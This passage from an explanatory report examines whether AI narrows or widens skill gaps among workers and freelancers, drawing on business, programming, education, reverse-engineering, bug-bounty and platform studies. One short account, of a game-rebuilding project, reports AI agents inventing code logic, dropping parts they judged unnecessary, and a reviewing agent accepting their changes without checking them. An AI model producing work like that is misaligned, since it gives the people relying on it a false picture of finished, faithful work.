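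The weaker and stronger halves used the advice differently. In the surveys, owners described the changes they had made to their businesses, and the researchers searched these descriptions for certain kinds of words. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to AI raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with AI were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention the adviser than those without it. They also used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests they made changes suited to their particular businesses.

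*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafe owner who started renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who brought in a detergent that customers wanted and sold cold sodas to people who were waiting. Weaker owners more often chose the generic suggestions that everyone received, such as lowering prices, which can greatly reduce profit. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20 on each sale. If it cuts the price by 10%, it makes only 10, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit.

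Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners had the judgement to pick out the advice that fitted their business. That is plausible, but 55% of stronger owners without AI mentioned discounts or advertising, about the same as the 53% of weaker owners with AI. The adviser seems to have moved weaker owners towards something stronger owners were already doing, so discounts and advertising can't be bad in general. They may work only in shops with healthy margins or a good location.

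Money could matter as well as judgement. The cybercafe owner needed cash to buy the gaming accessories, and a struggling competitor with the same idea might not have had the cash. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign particular pieces of advice at random, or give some owners money to carry them out. The trial's two months of surveys could also overstate the harm, because an advertisement costs money at once but may bring in customers months later.

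Otis and colleagues have changed their explanation. Their February 2024 draft suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but their later analysis found no such difference in the questions. The evidence that AI widened the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence on why it did.

Lack of experience with AI doesn't seem to be the reason. The paper's appendix shows that 36% of owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the adviser's effect didn't differ detectably between them and the rest. (The MIT Sloan article reports instead that 80% had never used any generative AI, which is incompatible with the appendix.)

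### Experienced programmers

Software is a better test of whether AI helps people who are already very good at their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each of the 246 tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Most who used AI chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

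The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

A freelancer who made the same mistake would earn less on fixed-price work. Suppose a programmer who charges $60 an hour expects AI to cut a ten-hour job by 20%, and so quotes $480 for eight hours. If the job takes 11.9 hours with AI, the programmer earns about $40 an hour. The mistake also casts doubt on surveys in which freelancers estimate how many hours AI saves them.

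AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results are uncertain, with confidence intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

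METR regards these numbers as weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Withholding such tasks could hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but the experiment would find no saving if the developer withheld the long task.

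METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. It also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some of them off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took.

Neither trial included beginners, so the trials can't show whether experts gain less than novices. The participants also knew their projects unusually well. A freelance programmer often starts with a client's unfamiliar code, and AI might help more there by explaining how the code works. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, however, cite evidence that people gain more from AI when they already know the project.

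Larger studies of programmers have produced conflicting results on whether more or less experienced developers gain more from AI. In the field experiments with 4,867 developers, the less experienced gained more, but Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 developers in which experienced developers gained most and early-career developers gained little.

### Can AI make up for less education?

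Everyone in Noy and Zhang's experiment had been to college, and everyone in the customer-support study already had the job. Employers had filtered out the people who would have struggled most. A study of one occupation can show that AI helps its weaker workers catch up, but it provides almost no information about people who never entered it.

In an invented example, three people take the same translation test. One speaks both languages but has no training, one is a weak professional translator, and one is a strong professional. AI might supply the knowledge the untrained person lacks, or it might help only people who know enough to spot its mistakes.

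| Test score | Without AI | With AI, if it supplies missing knowledge | With AI, if users need training to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Weak professional | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Strong professional | 90 | 92 | 92 |

In both cases, a study of professionals would find that the gap between the weak and the strong translator shrinks from 20 points to seven. But the untrained person ends up 17 points behind the strong translator in one case and 52 in the other. Researchers would see this difference only if their study included untrained people.

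Cruces and colleagues ran a trial of roughly this kind in Argentina in late 2025. It compared 520 people who had finished high school but less than half of a postsecondary degree with 654 people who had completed more than half of one. The participants, aged 25 to 45, answered an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. The task was to study a short report with a chart and a table, answer three questions about the problem and propose a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

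The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Zero is the average score of less educated people without AI.

| Average score | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The less educated with AI did much better than the more educated without it. These figures probably understate the benefit of using AI, because 16% of the people given the assistant didn't use it for the task, and about 13% of the control group seem to have broken the rules by using other AI tools.

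The gap between less and more educated people narrowed less when everyone answered questions about the task right afterwards, without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than less educated people who hadn't, but scored 0.20 standard deviations below more educated people who had used it. Among people who hadn't used the assistant, the gap was 0.30, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

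Spending longer on the task seems to have helped people retain more. Among those who asked the assistant for a lot of help, fast and slow workers handed in equally good answers, but the slower ones did far better on the later questions. People chose how long to spend, so the difference may partly reflect motivation. Still, a freelancer who pastes an AI-written market analysis into a report could struggle to answer the client's questions about it the next day.

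The chat records may partly explain why more educated people kept a small lead. Both groups sent about three messages on average and asked for help with a similar share of the task, but more educated people gave more detailed instructions and more often organized the work into steps. Less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to copy the assistant's text in full.

The trial is good evidence that AI can make up for a lack of general education on a clear office task, but much weaker evidence about skilled trades or professions. Cruces and colleagues designed the task to require no specialist knowledge. In specialist work such as drafting a contract, someone without legal training who uses AI may not notice a missing clause. They also chose a task that less educated people would find hard. In a British study they cite, education made no difference to performance without AI, so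 there was no education gap for AI to close.

Only about 15% of the Argentine participants were self-employed or employers. They all had the same assistant for free, which removes the differences in adoption and payment that exist outside an experiment.

General education may matter less than skill with AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, asked people similar to early-career knowledge workers to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model improved average performance. The ability to get useful answers from the model, filter them and check them predicted who gained, but grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this ability gained little or did worse.

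Anand and Idan randomly assigned access to the model, but they couldn't randomly assign the ability to use it. People who check AI's answers may also be more patient or careful in general, so training someone to write better prompts might not produce the same gain. They also found that results became less unequal when they gave people concept maps, which show how the ideas in a subject fit together. A freelancer could get similar support from a checklist for reviewing a contract or a website, without an employer to provide it.

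### Why the results differ

The trials differ in what people had to do as well as in who took part:

| Source | Participants | Work | Average result with AI | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 college-educated professionals | Set writing tasks | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | Weaker writers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 customer-support workers | Customers' problems | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Less experienced and less skilled workers |
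| Otis and colleagues | 640 Kenyan business owners | Running their own business | No detectable change | Owners who were already doing well |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced developers | Their own software projects | 19% more time | Not compared by skill |
| METR | 57 experienced developers | Their own software projects | 4% to 18% less time, uncertain | Not compared by skill |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 Argentine adults | One set business problem | Large improvement | Less educated people |
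| Anand and Idan | People similar to early-career knowledge workers | Learning a technical subject | Higher performance | People skilled at using AI |

AI tends to narrow gaps when someone else has already decided what needs doing. In the Argentine trial, the boss's email contained the questions, so participants could give them to the assistant and get a usable answer. Kenyan shopkeepers had to decide which problem to raise, which of the many suggestions to follow and how much to spend on them. The AI adviser made ideas easier to get, but owners still had to choose among them, and the stronger owners probably had an advantage in doing so.

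Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues similarly distinguish simple from complex tasks, based on how much knowledge a task needs, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context it requires. In their review, novices tend to gain most on simple tasks, while results on complex ones are mixed. The distinction isn't sharp, since the consultants at Boston Consulting Group did demanding business work and the weaker half still gained more. In a university debating competition that Cruces and colleagues cite, AI helped stronger debaters more, even though a debate has a set topic.

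Independent workers both complete set tasks and make business decisions. When a freelance translator is given a document to translate by a deadline, AI may well bring a weak translator closer to a strong one. The same translator also has to choose a specialty, set a price and decide whether to advertise, which is more like running the Kenyan shops. AI could therefore improve a struggling freelancer's translations but also suggest a price cut that the freelancer can't afford. An employed translator faces less of that risk because an employer makes those decisions.

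How easily people can check the result also matters. A support worker usually finds out soon whether the customer's problem has gone away. In software reverse engineering, another field where beginners and experts have used AI in an experiment, people can compare the rebuilt program with the original. But a shopkeeper who runs an advertisement never sees what sales would have been without it. Quick feedback should help weaker workers most, because it lets them reject bad suggestions they couldn't have recognized beforehand.

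However, checking takes time, and a quick test can miss problems. The projects in METR's first trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, so code that ran correctly could still need more work before it was accepted. A freelancer building a small website can usually work to a looser standard, and AI may save more time on that kind of work.

The age of the tools is the hardest difference to account for. Noy and Zhang tested an early ChatGPT, the Kenyan adviser used GPT-4 and had no access to a shop's accounts, and the Argentine assistant could only chat. Current agents can carry out long jobs by themselves. An agent that reads a shop's accounts might warn the owner that a discount would wipe out the profit, which would help weaker owners most, but it might also carry out a bad plan faster.

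In a model by Benzell and Myers, which Cruces and colleagues summarize, inequality can fall and then rise, or the reverse, as AI improves. The result depends partly on whether people who are good at one task also tend to be good at the others. Suppose one of two freelance designers is better at drawing. If AI takes over the drawing, the gap between them shrinks unless the better artist is also better at working out what the client wants. Once AI can do that too, the gap could shrink again, or the remaining advantage could go to whoever is better at finding clients.

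## Novices and experts in software reverse engineering

Software reverse engineering means working out what a finished program does, or rebuilding its source code, without the original source. In one experiment, beginners and experts did this work with and without AI. In a later study, researchers gave the same tasks to AI models working alone. Together, the two studies make it possible to ask how much a beginner gains from AI and how long that gain is likely to remain useful.

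### What the work involves

Programmers write source code in a form people can read. A compiler then translates it into processor instructions and discards most of what helped people follow the code. A line such as "total = price × quantity" becomes a few instructions that multiply two numbers and store the result.

A decompiler, such as IDA Pro or Ghidra, turns those instructions back into something like source code. It can't recover names that no longer exist, so the line may come back as "v3 = a1 × a2". Yang, Grandel and colleagues explain in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* that the original types are often missing too, so the analyst may not know whether a number is a price or a date.

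The analyst has to work out what each value means from how the program uses it. Experienced analysts recognize a standard compression routine by its structure and know which functions they can ignore, while a beginner may spend an hour on a function that doesn't matter.

Independent workers reverse engineer software for several reasons. A freelancer might help a company that still depends on a stock-control program whose author left no source code. Others look for security flaws, which many software companies pay outsiders to report under schemes called bug bounties. Hobbyists take old video games apart. They include speedrunners looking for glitches, archivists trying to recreate lost code, and people who want to run or modify a game on a new machine, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026).

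The best data on who uses AI for reverse engineering come from *Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026. In 2024 and 2025 they surveyed 153 people who had used language models for this work. Students made up 43%, employees 27%, academic researchers 17% and freelancers 9%. Respondents could give several reasons for reverse engineering, and 110 did it as a hobby or out of passion, while 79 did it for work or research.

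About a third of respondents used AI often or always when reverse engineering. (The paper's text gives 32%, but the counts in its appendix come to 34%.) Most had mixed opinions of it. When asked whether AI was useful, 104 chose "sometimes yes, sometimes no", 36 answered yes and 13 answered no. Everyone surveyed had already used AI, so the survey can't show how many reverse engineers have adopted it. The sample also includes only 14 freelancers, too few to compare with employees.

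### The experiment

Basque and colleagues recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts from the survey for the experiment. The experts had six years of experience on average and the novices two. Each person studied two small programs of 26 functions each, and had an AI assistant for one of them, chosen at random. The assistant could summarize a function, suggest names, identify well-known algorithms, look for flaws and answer questions. It ran on models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

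Participants then explained in writing how the program worked and how someone could access a protected file inside it. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, with a point for each of seven facts and one for a complete solution. The main measure was the understanding rate, the score divided by the time in minutes. Someone who scored 4 after 80 minutes would have a rate of 0.05.

Novices averaged 0.04 without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise of about 98% based on the unrounded averages. That put them close to the experts, who averaged about 0.08 and improved only slightly with AI. The result resembles the levelling effect in writing and customer support.

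Basque and colleagues also give 0.06 as the novices' rate without AI, which would make the gain much smaller than 98%. That figure is probably an average of the sessions with and without AI, so the 98% looks right. The scores printed beside the 0.06, 3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts, match the averages for all sessions elsewhere in the paper, and 0.06 is roughly midway between 0.04 and 0.07.

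However, the rate doubles whether someone reaches the same score in half the time or scores twice as much in the same time. The first would let a freelancer on a fixed fee take on more jobs, while the second would give the client a better answer without making the freelancer faster. Basque and colleagues don't report the novices' scores and times separately with and without AI, so either could have produced the gain.

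Individual rates also varied widely around the averages. When Basque and colleagues ranked all participants by their rate with AI, novices held five of the top ten places and nine of the bottom ten. The top ten averaged 0.17 and the bottom ten 0.02. If the five novices at the top were typical of the top ten, they account for about half of the combined rate of all 24 novices. More than a third of the novices remained far behind, although EURECOM, a French graduate school whose researchers took part, describes AI as an equalizer in its summary.

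The top ten performers sent the AI an average of 29 requests and the bottom ten sent 37, a difference that could be due to chance. The bottom ten asked repeat questions about the same function twice as often, while most of the top ten asked when they first opened a function and then carried on by themselves. Asking early and then working alone may be a good habit to copy, but people who are stuck also have more reason to ask again. Previous experience of using AI for reverse engineering made no detectable difference. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anand and Idan's finding that skill with AI predicted who gained, since someone can use a tool often without using it well.

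### Why experts gained so little

AI changed how experts spent their time more than how quickly they understood the program. With AI, they worked through four functions containing standard algorithms much faster but spent longer on two custom functions, perhaps because they moved the time they saved to the harder code. A freelance expert whose clients mostly bring unusual software would gain little from such a tool.

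AI also misled some participants. Three reported a security flaw that didn't exist after the assistant suggested it, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. Asking the assistant to look for flaws was associated with lower scores. One expert admitted to "relying a bit too much on the LLM support" and missing important details. Overall, though, ten explanations written with AI contained at least one misunderstanding, the same number as without it.

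The assistant's suggested names may have helped less than they seemed to. People who worked out more names, types and comments themselves tended to understand the program better, but entries filled in by AI showed no such link. Choosing a name forces someone to decide what a piece of code is for, and AI can remove that step. Participants who read an AI summary and then named the function themselves, however, tended to do better.

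A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave 40 people, mostly students, short pieces of decompiled code, some with names and types suggested by an older machine-learning tool. Participants preferred the version with suggestions but understood it little better, so a survey of their preferences alone would have overstated the tool's value.

### How far the result applies

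The experiment is good evidence that AI helped some beginners with these two programs, but it has limits. Basque and colleagues recruited participants mainly through personal and professional contacts, including people at eight universities and six security companies. These participants may be more capable or more interested in AI than a typical freelancer. They also classified themselves as novices or experts. The two groups did differ in scores and years of experience, but a novice with two years of practice still has much more experience than most members of the public.

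The programs were small, contained none of the tricks companies use to make code hard to read, and came without the tools analysts normally use to watch a program run. It is also unclear how many participants found the tasks representative of real software, because the paper's text reports 81% but its table of answers implies 65%.

The results are also imprecise because each group had 24 people. Basque and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between experts and novices with AI, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. They also tested the gains of novices and experts separately. Finding a significant gain in only one group is weaker evidence of levelling than a direct test showing that novices gained more.

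The published survey results cover age, occupation and experience but not educational qualifications. They include 66 students, who could be anyone from first-year undergraduates to people close to a doctorate. The results therefore can't show whether AI helps a self-taught programmer without a degree catch up with a computer science graduate. The novices and experts differ in experience, and some of the novices may be better educated than the experts.

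### When AI does the task alone

In October 2026, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine AI models in *Humans vs. Machines*. Each model could operate IDA Pro by itself and tried each task five times. Another model graded the explanations on the seven facts from the first study, and its grades matched human judges' grades 94.5% of the time in a sample of 200.

| Who did the task | Score on first program (out of 7) | Score on second program (out of 7) |
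|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The other three models scored almost nothing on the first program and between 2.0 and 2.4 on the second. The best three needed about 11 minutes for either program, while the top ten people took an average of 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. (The three human groups add up to all 48 participants, so the top ten probably include people who had AI help, although Doria and colleagues call them unassisted in one place.)

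Doria and colleagues tested whether they could rule out that a model was more than one point worse than the top ten people, which is a stricter test than looking for a difference. They could rule this out for the best three models on both programs. The same test would have been useful in the first study, where the claim that novices reached "expert level" depends on a failure to find a difference.

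The source code of the two programs was public before some of the models finished training, so their training data may have included it. Such exposure can't easily explain newer results on SRE-Bench, whose reverse-engineering tasks were built from private programs. According to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

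Program size is a more serious limit. The strongest models jumped around the program, read most of it and rarely went back, which works only if a model can hold all the code at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs against a capacity of a million tokens (the units of text that models process). The share that was too large ranged from 1.9% among Linux system programs to 39.1% among Windows applications. Someone may still need to decide which parts of these larger programs matter.

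The freelancer's choice of model and setup also makes a large difference. Gemma, which can run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the first program when it had to fetch code piece by piece, but 6.8 when Doria and colleagues gave it the whole decompiled program at once. It showed no comparable gain on the second program. A freelancer who knows how to prepare the material might get expert-level work from a cheap model on some jobs.

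### What a novice's gain is worth

A hypothetical job shows how the value of a novice's gain could change as AI improves. A client wants to know how an old program stores its records. A novice who charges $30 an hour needs four hours, and an expert who charges $60 an hour needs two, so either would cost the client $120. An assistant like the one in the first study cuts the novice's time to two hours and leaves the expert's unchanged. The novice can now undercut the expert by charging $60 for the job.

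Then a model that works alone does the job for $5. The client no longer needs anyone to read the code, but may want someone to confirm that the answer is right before moving ten years of customer records. The expert can still charge $30 if that check takes half an hour. A novice who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake has nothing left to sell, even though AI had recently doubled their speed.

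In this example, AI first narrows the gap between the two freelancers and then widens it. But if the client could check the answer, for example by opening the records in a new program and seeing whether they looked right, the client might hire neither of them. The two studies can't show which outcome is more likely because neither measured how well novices and experts check the work of a model that has done the whole task.

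Novices might also be paid for finding clients, asking the right questions or taking responsibility for the result, rather than for reading the code. Those skills don't depend much on reverse engineering, and the experiment didn't measure them.

### Rebuilding video games

Many video game hobbyists practise matching decompilation, in which they write source code that compiles into exactly the same bytes as the original game, so a computer can do some of the checking. Volunteers used to spend hours adjusting a single function by hand. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that this work suits AI because an agent can try a piece of code, run the comparison, and keep trying for hours without a person to grade it.

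However, source code can compile to matching bytes without being good code. Willison (2025) quotes the hobbyist Chris Lewis, who used Claude to help rebuild a 1999 snowboarding game. Lewis wants the result to look like something a programmer of the time could plausibly have written, and comparing bytes can't test that.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes what can go wrong without an automatic check. With help from other hobbyists, Heumann spent three months rebuilding a first-person shooter, using two premium AI subscriptions and more than 500 billion tokens. After a month, four agents had worked through about 80% of the game. The rebuilt version started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and its code was easy to read.

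But the code was wrong in many places. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out parts they considered unnecessary. One agent reviewed the others' work, but it often accepted their reasons for changes without comparing the result with the original. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic test that would pass or fail each function. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009) and reports that 83% of its functions now match the original exactly.

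Heumann's account is a single case, but it suggests why expertise still mattered. A beginner could easily have stopped when the game started and the maps loaded. Setting up a good test also required knowing what should count as correct. But once such a test exists, a beginner can use it too, which could make the expert's advantage temporary.

Recent projects also owe much of their speed to earlier volunteers. TechSpot reports that people had already worked for five or six years on many of the games in the news, and that AI mostly finished the last part. The person who runs the agents at the end may get the attention for work that others mostly did.

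### The closing of decomp.dev

Disputes over that kind of credit helped end decomp.dev, a site that tracked the progress of game decompilation projects. The site dates from 2024, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. Its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced on 15 October 2026 that it would close.

Encounter objected to how some people used AI, not to AI itself. As Koebler reports, the announcement acknowledged that AI can speed up decompilation a great deal with guidance, human input and code review. Encounter complained that some people copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and contributed little to the originals, and that others rushed out barely working PC versions while volunteers were still rebuilding the code. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) adds that Encounter saw research as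 the main purpose of decompilation, and thought that people who used AI to produce instant PC versions often didn't understand the code.

The site's progress bars had motivated volunteers when each fraction of a percent took effort. With AI, anyone could raise the percentage by spending more on tokens. In *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, McClure (2026) reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether.

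AI tools helped people who wanted to play old games on new computers, and people who could now attempt projects that once needed a team. Skilled volunteers could also work faster, but they lost some of the recognition and company that had made the work worthwhile. Most of this work is unpaid, so these changes did not necessarily affect anyone's income.

AI may still affect earnings indirectly. A freelancer without a degree could once point to years of public contributions as proof of skill. If a finished project might be mostly the work of AI agents, a client can learn less from it about the person who published it. This would probably hurt beginners most, because experts often have older work that AI couldn't have done at the time.

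Independent developers who sell software face a more direct threat. Koebler reports that small game developers complain of AI-made clones of their games, which people can produce without decompiling or otherwise examining the original code. Developers can lose sales to these clones whether or not they use AI themselves. This is an example of the falling prices that theory predicts for easily copied work.

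### Pay for reported flaws

Bug bounties connect this skill to income more directly than games do. A company pays for a valid report of a security flaw, and the person who sends it needs no employer or degree. If AI helped beginners find real flaws, it might give them a new source of side income.

AI has also made it easy to send reports of flaws that don't exist. Around the start of October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its products through its open-source bounty scheme. *Google stopped paying for tails* (Martin, 2026) reports the company's explanation that automated submissions had risen sharply and the great majority were invalid. Google expects to say more about the scheme's future in early 2027. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes the same complaint from other large technology companies.

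HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026) notes that AI has greatly reduced the cost of finding possible flaws, but a company that runs a bug bounty still has to pay for checking the false ones. Suppose it spends $100 of staff time on each report. If one report in five is valid, the company spends $500 on checking for every real flaw. If only one in fifty is valid, it spends $5,000 and may decide that the bounty isn't worth running. Honest and skilled reporters would then lose a source of income because of other people's bad reports.

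In July, GitHub, which hosts software projects, also responded to a flood of AI-generated reports by splitting its bug bounty into public and private schemes (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). If companies admit people to private schemes based on their past reports, established researchers will keep access to the better work while newcomers compete in the crowded public scheme. AI could then make it harder for beginners to get paid for finding flaws, even as it makes the flaws easier to find.

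Even valid reports may earn less if many people use the same tool. If ten people use the same model to find the same $1,000 flaw in a program, and the scheme pays only the first to report it, they earn an average of $100 each. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that this leaves an opening for human experts, because people who use the same models miss the same flaws. Sprague is the chief executive of HackerOne, which runs bounty schemes and depends on human experts. Martin, who writes for a company that sells security tools, thinks reports have become a commodity and the value now lies in confirming and fixing flaws.

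Both arguments suggest an advantage for people who can do more than pass on a model's answer, but neither includes evidence of what those people earn. The coverage of Google and GitHub doesn't give payments per person either, and Basque and colleagues didn't publish participants' incomes. Bounty platforms could supply some of this data, because they record who sent each report, whether it was valid and how much it earned. Records covering the same people from before they used AI would show whether newcomers' share of the payments had grown. Researchers would still have to ask about education separately.

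## Which freelancers lost or gained work on online platforms

Most studies of online labour platforms compare trades in which a chatbot can do much of the work with trades in which it can't. They agree that demand for writing and translation fell after ChatGPT was released, but seem to disagree on whether established freelancers or beginners lost more. Researchers use the platforms' records of who did each job and what it paid to compare hiring and earnings before and after a new tool appeared, but these records don't identify AI users.

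### Writers and designers after ChatGPT

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses public Upwork profiles, which list each freelancer's past jobs and earnings. The researchers collected 568,647 profiles and kept about 80,000 people who had completed at least one job, worked in a single field and passed a check for fake jobs. The affected group offered writing, proofreading or copyediting. The comparison group worked in other fields, such as software development, excluding design and art, which image generators had already begun to change. The data run from January 2022 to April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release.

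The method is difference-in-differences, in this form:

*Y*<sub>it</sub> = β(Post<sub>t</sub> × *T*<sub>i</sub>) + γ*X*<sub>it</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>it</sub>

*Y* is the number of jobs or the income of freelancer *i* in month *t*. Post is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it, and *T* is 1 for writers and 0 for everyone else, so β is the difference between the change among writers and the change among everyone else. α removes lasting differences between freelancers, such as talent, and δ removes changes that affected everyone in a given month. *X* contains ratings and past work on the platform, and ε is the variation left unexplained.

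Hui and colleagues report that writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. Designers, artists and image editors had almost the same losses (2.1% and 5.2%) after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. In both cases, the affected and comparison groups had followed similar trends before the tools came out, and the losses grew over the following months.

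The 2% figure probably understates the loss of jobs. In an average month only 18% of the freelancers got any work, so most of the monthly job counts are zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Hui and colleagues used a similar function, the inverse hyperbolic sine. A change of 0.02 in this function is close to a 2% change when the count is large, but not when it is usually zero or one.

The paper's other results imply a larger fall. The share of writers who got a job in a given month dropped by 1.2 percentage points, or about 7% relative to the 18% average, and those who still found work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these amount to a fall of about 11% (0.933 × 0.953 = 0.89). A count model in the appendix estimates the fall at about 14% (95% confidence interval 4% to 24%). The same model gives no clear result for designers.

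The fall in earnings is less certain. Without the adjustment for ratings and past work, the estimate for writers shrinks to 3.5%, which could be due to chance. When Hui and colleagues compared writers with freelancers who had similar records, the estimate rose to 7.4%. Months with no earnings are a problem here too, because they make the size of the estimate depend on the unit of money. A fall in monthly earnings from $200 to zero counts as a drop of 6.0 if the researchers measure income in dollars, but 10.6 if they use cents.

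All these estimates measure changes in one trade relative to others. If AI brought programmers more work, comparing writers with them overstates how much work the writers lost. Hui and colleagues think their estimates instead understate the losses, because ChatGPT probably took some work from the comparison group too.

### Did the best freelancers lose most?

The claim that top freelancers suffered most reached the public through *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the association that published the paper. In it, Hui states that each 1% increase in past earnings brought an additional 0.5% drop in job opportunities and a 1.7% drop in monthly income. The income figure can't be right, because it would mean that a writer who had earned 60% more than another would lose an additional 102% of their income.

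The press release's figures come from a table in which the coefficients on past earnings are −0.005 for jobs and −0.017 for income. Past earnings are measured on a roughly logarithmic scale, where one unit is about a 2.7-fold difference. An extra 1% of past earnings therefore goes with an additional drop of about 0.005% in jobs and 0.017% in income, a hundredth of what the press release reports. The paper's text contains the same mistake. A writer with ten times the past earnings of another lost about 1.2% more jobs and 3.9% more income, though the income result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

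The pattern is stronger in design and art, where freelancers with ten times the past earnings lost about 2.5% more jobs and 7.6% more income. In an earlier version of the paper, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) split freelancers at the median of past earnings instead. In the upper half, writers lost an additional 1.2% of jobs, while designers lost an additional 7% of jobs and 14% of income.

However, the calculation could produce much of this pattern even if AI reduced everyone's work by the same percentage. For example, 100 busy writers might get 60 jobs a month between them and 100 occasional writers ten, with nobody getting more than one. If both groups lose a tenth of their jobs, the busy writers lose six and the occasional writers lose one. On the scale that Hui and colleagues used, going from one job to none counts as a drop of 0.88, so the average falls by 0.053 in the busy group and 0.009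 in the other. The busy writers' loss appears six times as large, although both groups lost the same percentage. Established freelancers are usually busier, so the study is decent evidence that a good record didn't protect them, but weak evidence that they lost a larger share of their work.

Hui and colleagues suggest several reasons why top freelancers might really have lost more. Weaker freelancers may have adopted AI more readily and gained more from it, as in the writing experiments. Top freelancers also charged more and didn't cut their prices much after AI arrived, which would have made a cheap substitute more attractive to their clients. Or they may have done different work from weaker freelancers. The profiles don't show who used AI, so Hui and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

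### Which kinds of work shrank and which grew

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) studied job postings instead of people. They used software to sort postings from a large freelance platform into 116 groups by skill. They then used the AI model GPT-4o to label each group as substitutable (AI can do the work), complementary (AI makes the worker more useful) or unaffected.

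After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelancers grew overall, but only for skills that complement AI or are unaffected by it. For work that AI can substitute for, such as writing and translation, Teutloff and colleagues found 20% to 50% less demand than the earlier trend implied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI creates new winners and losers in the labour market* explains that they measured these changes relative to the unaffected skills, so a general slump in freelancing is an unlikely cause.

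The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues adds that the study covered about 3 million postings between January 2021 and September 2023, and that short jobs in the substitutable groups fell most. Demand for machine learning skills grew by 24%, and demand for people who build AI chatbots nearly tripled. But in complementary work generally, clients posted fewer jobs for novices. (Del Rio-Chanona worked on both the study and the review.)

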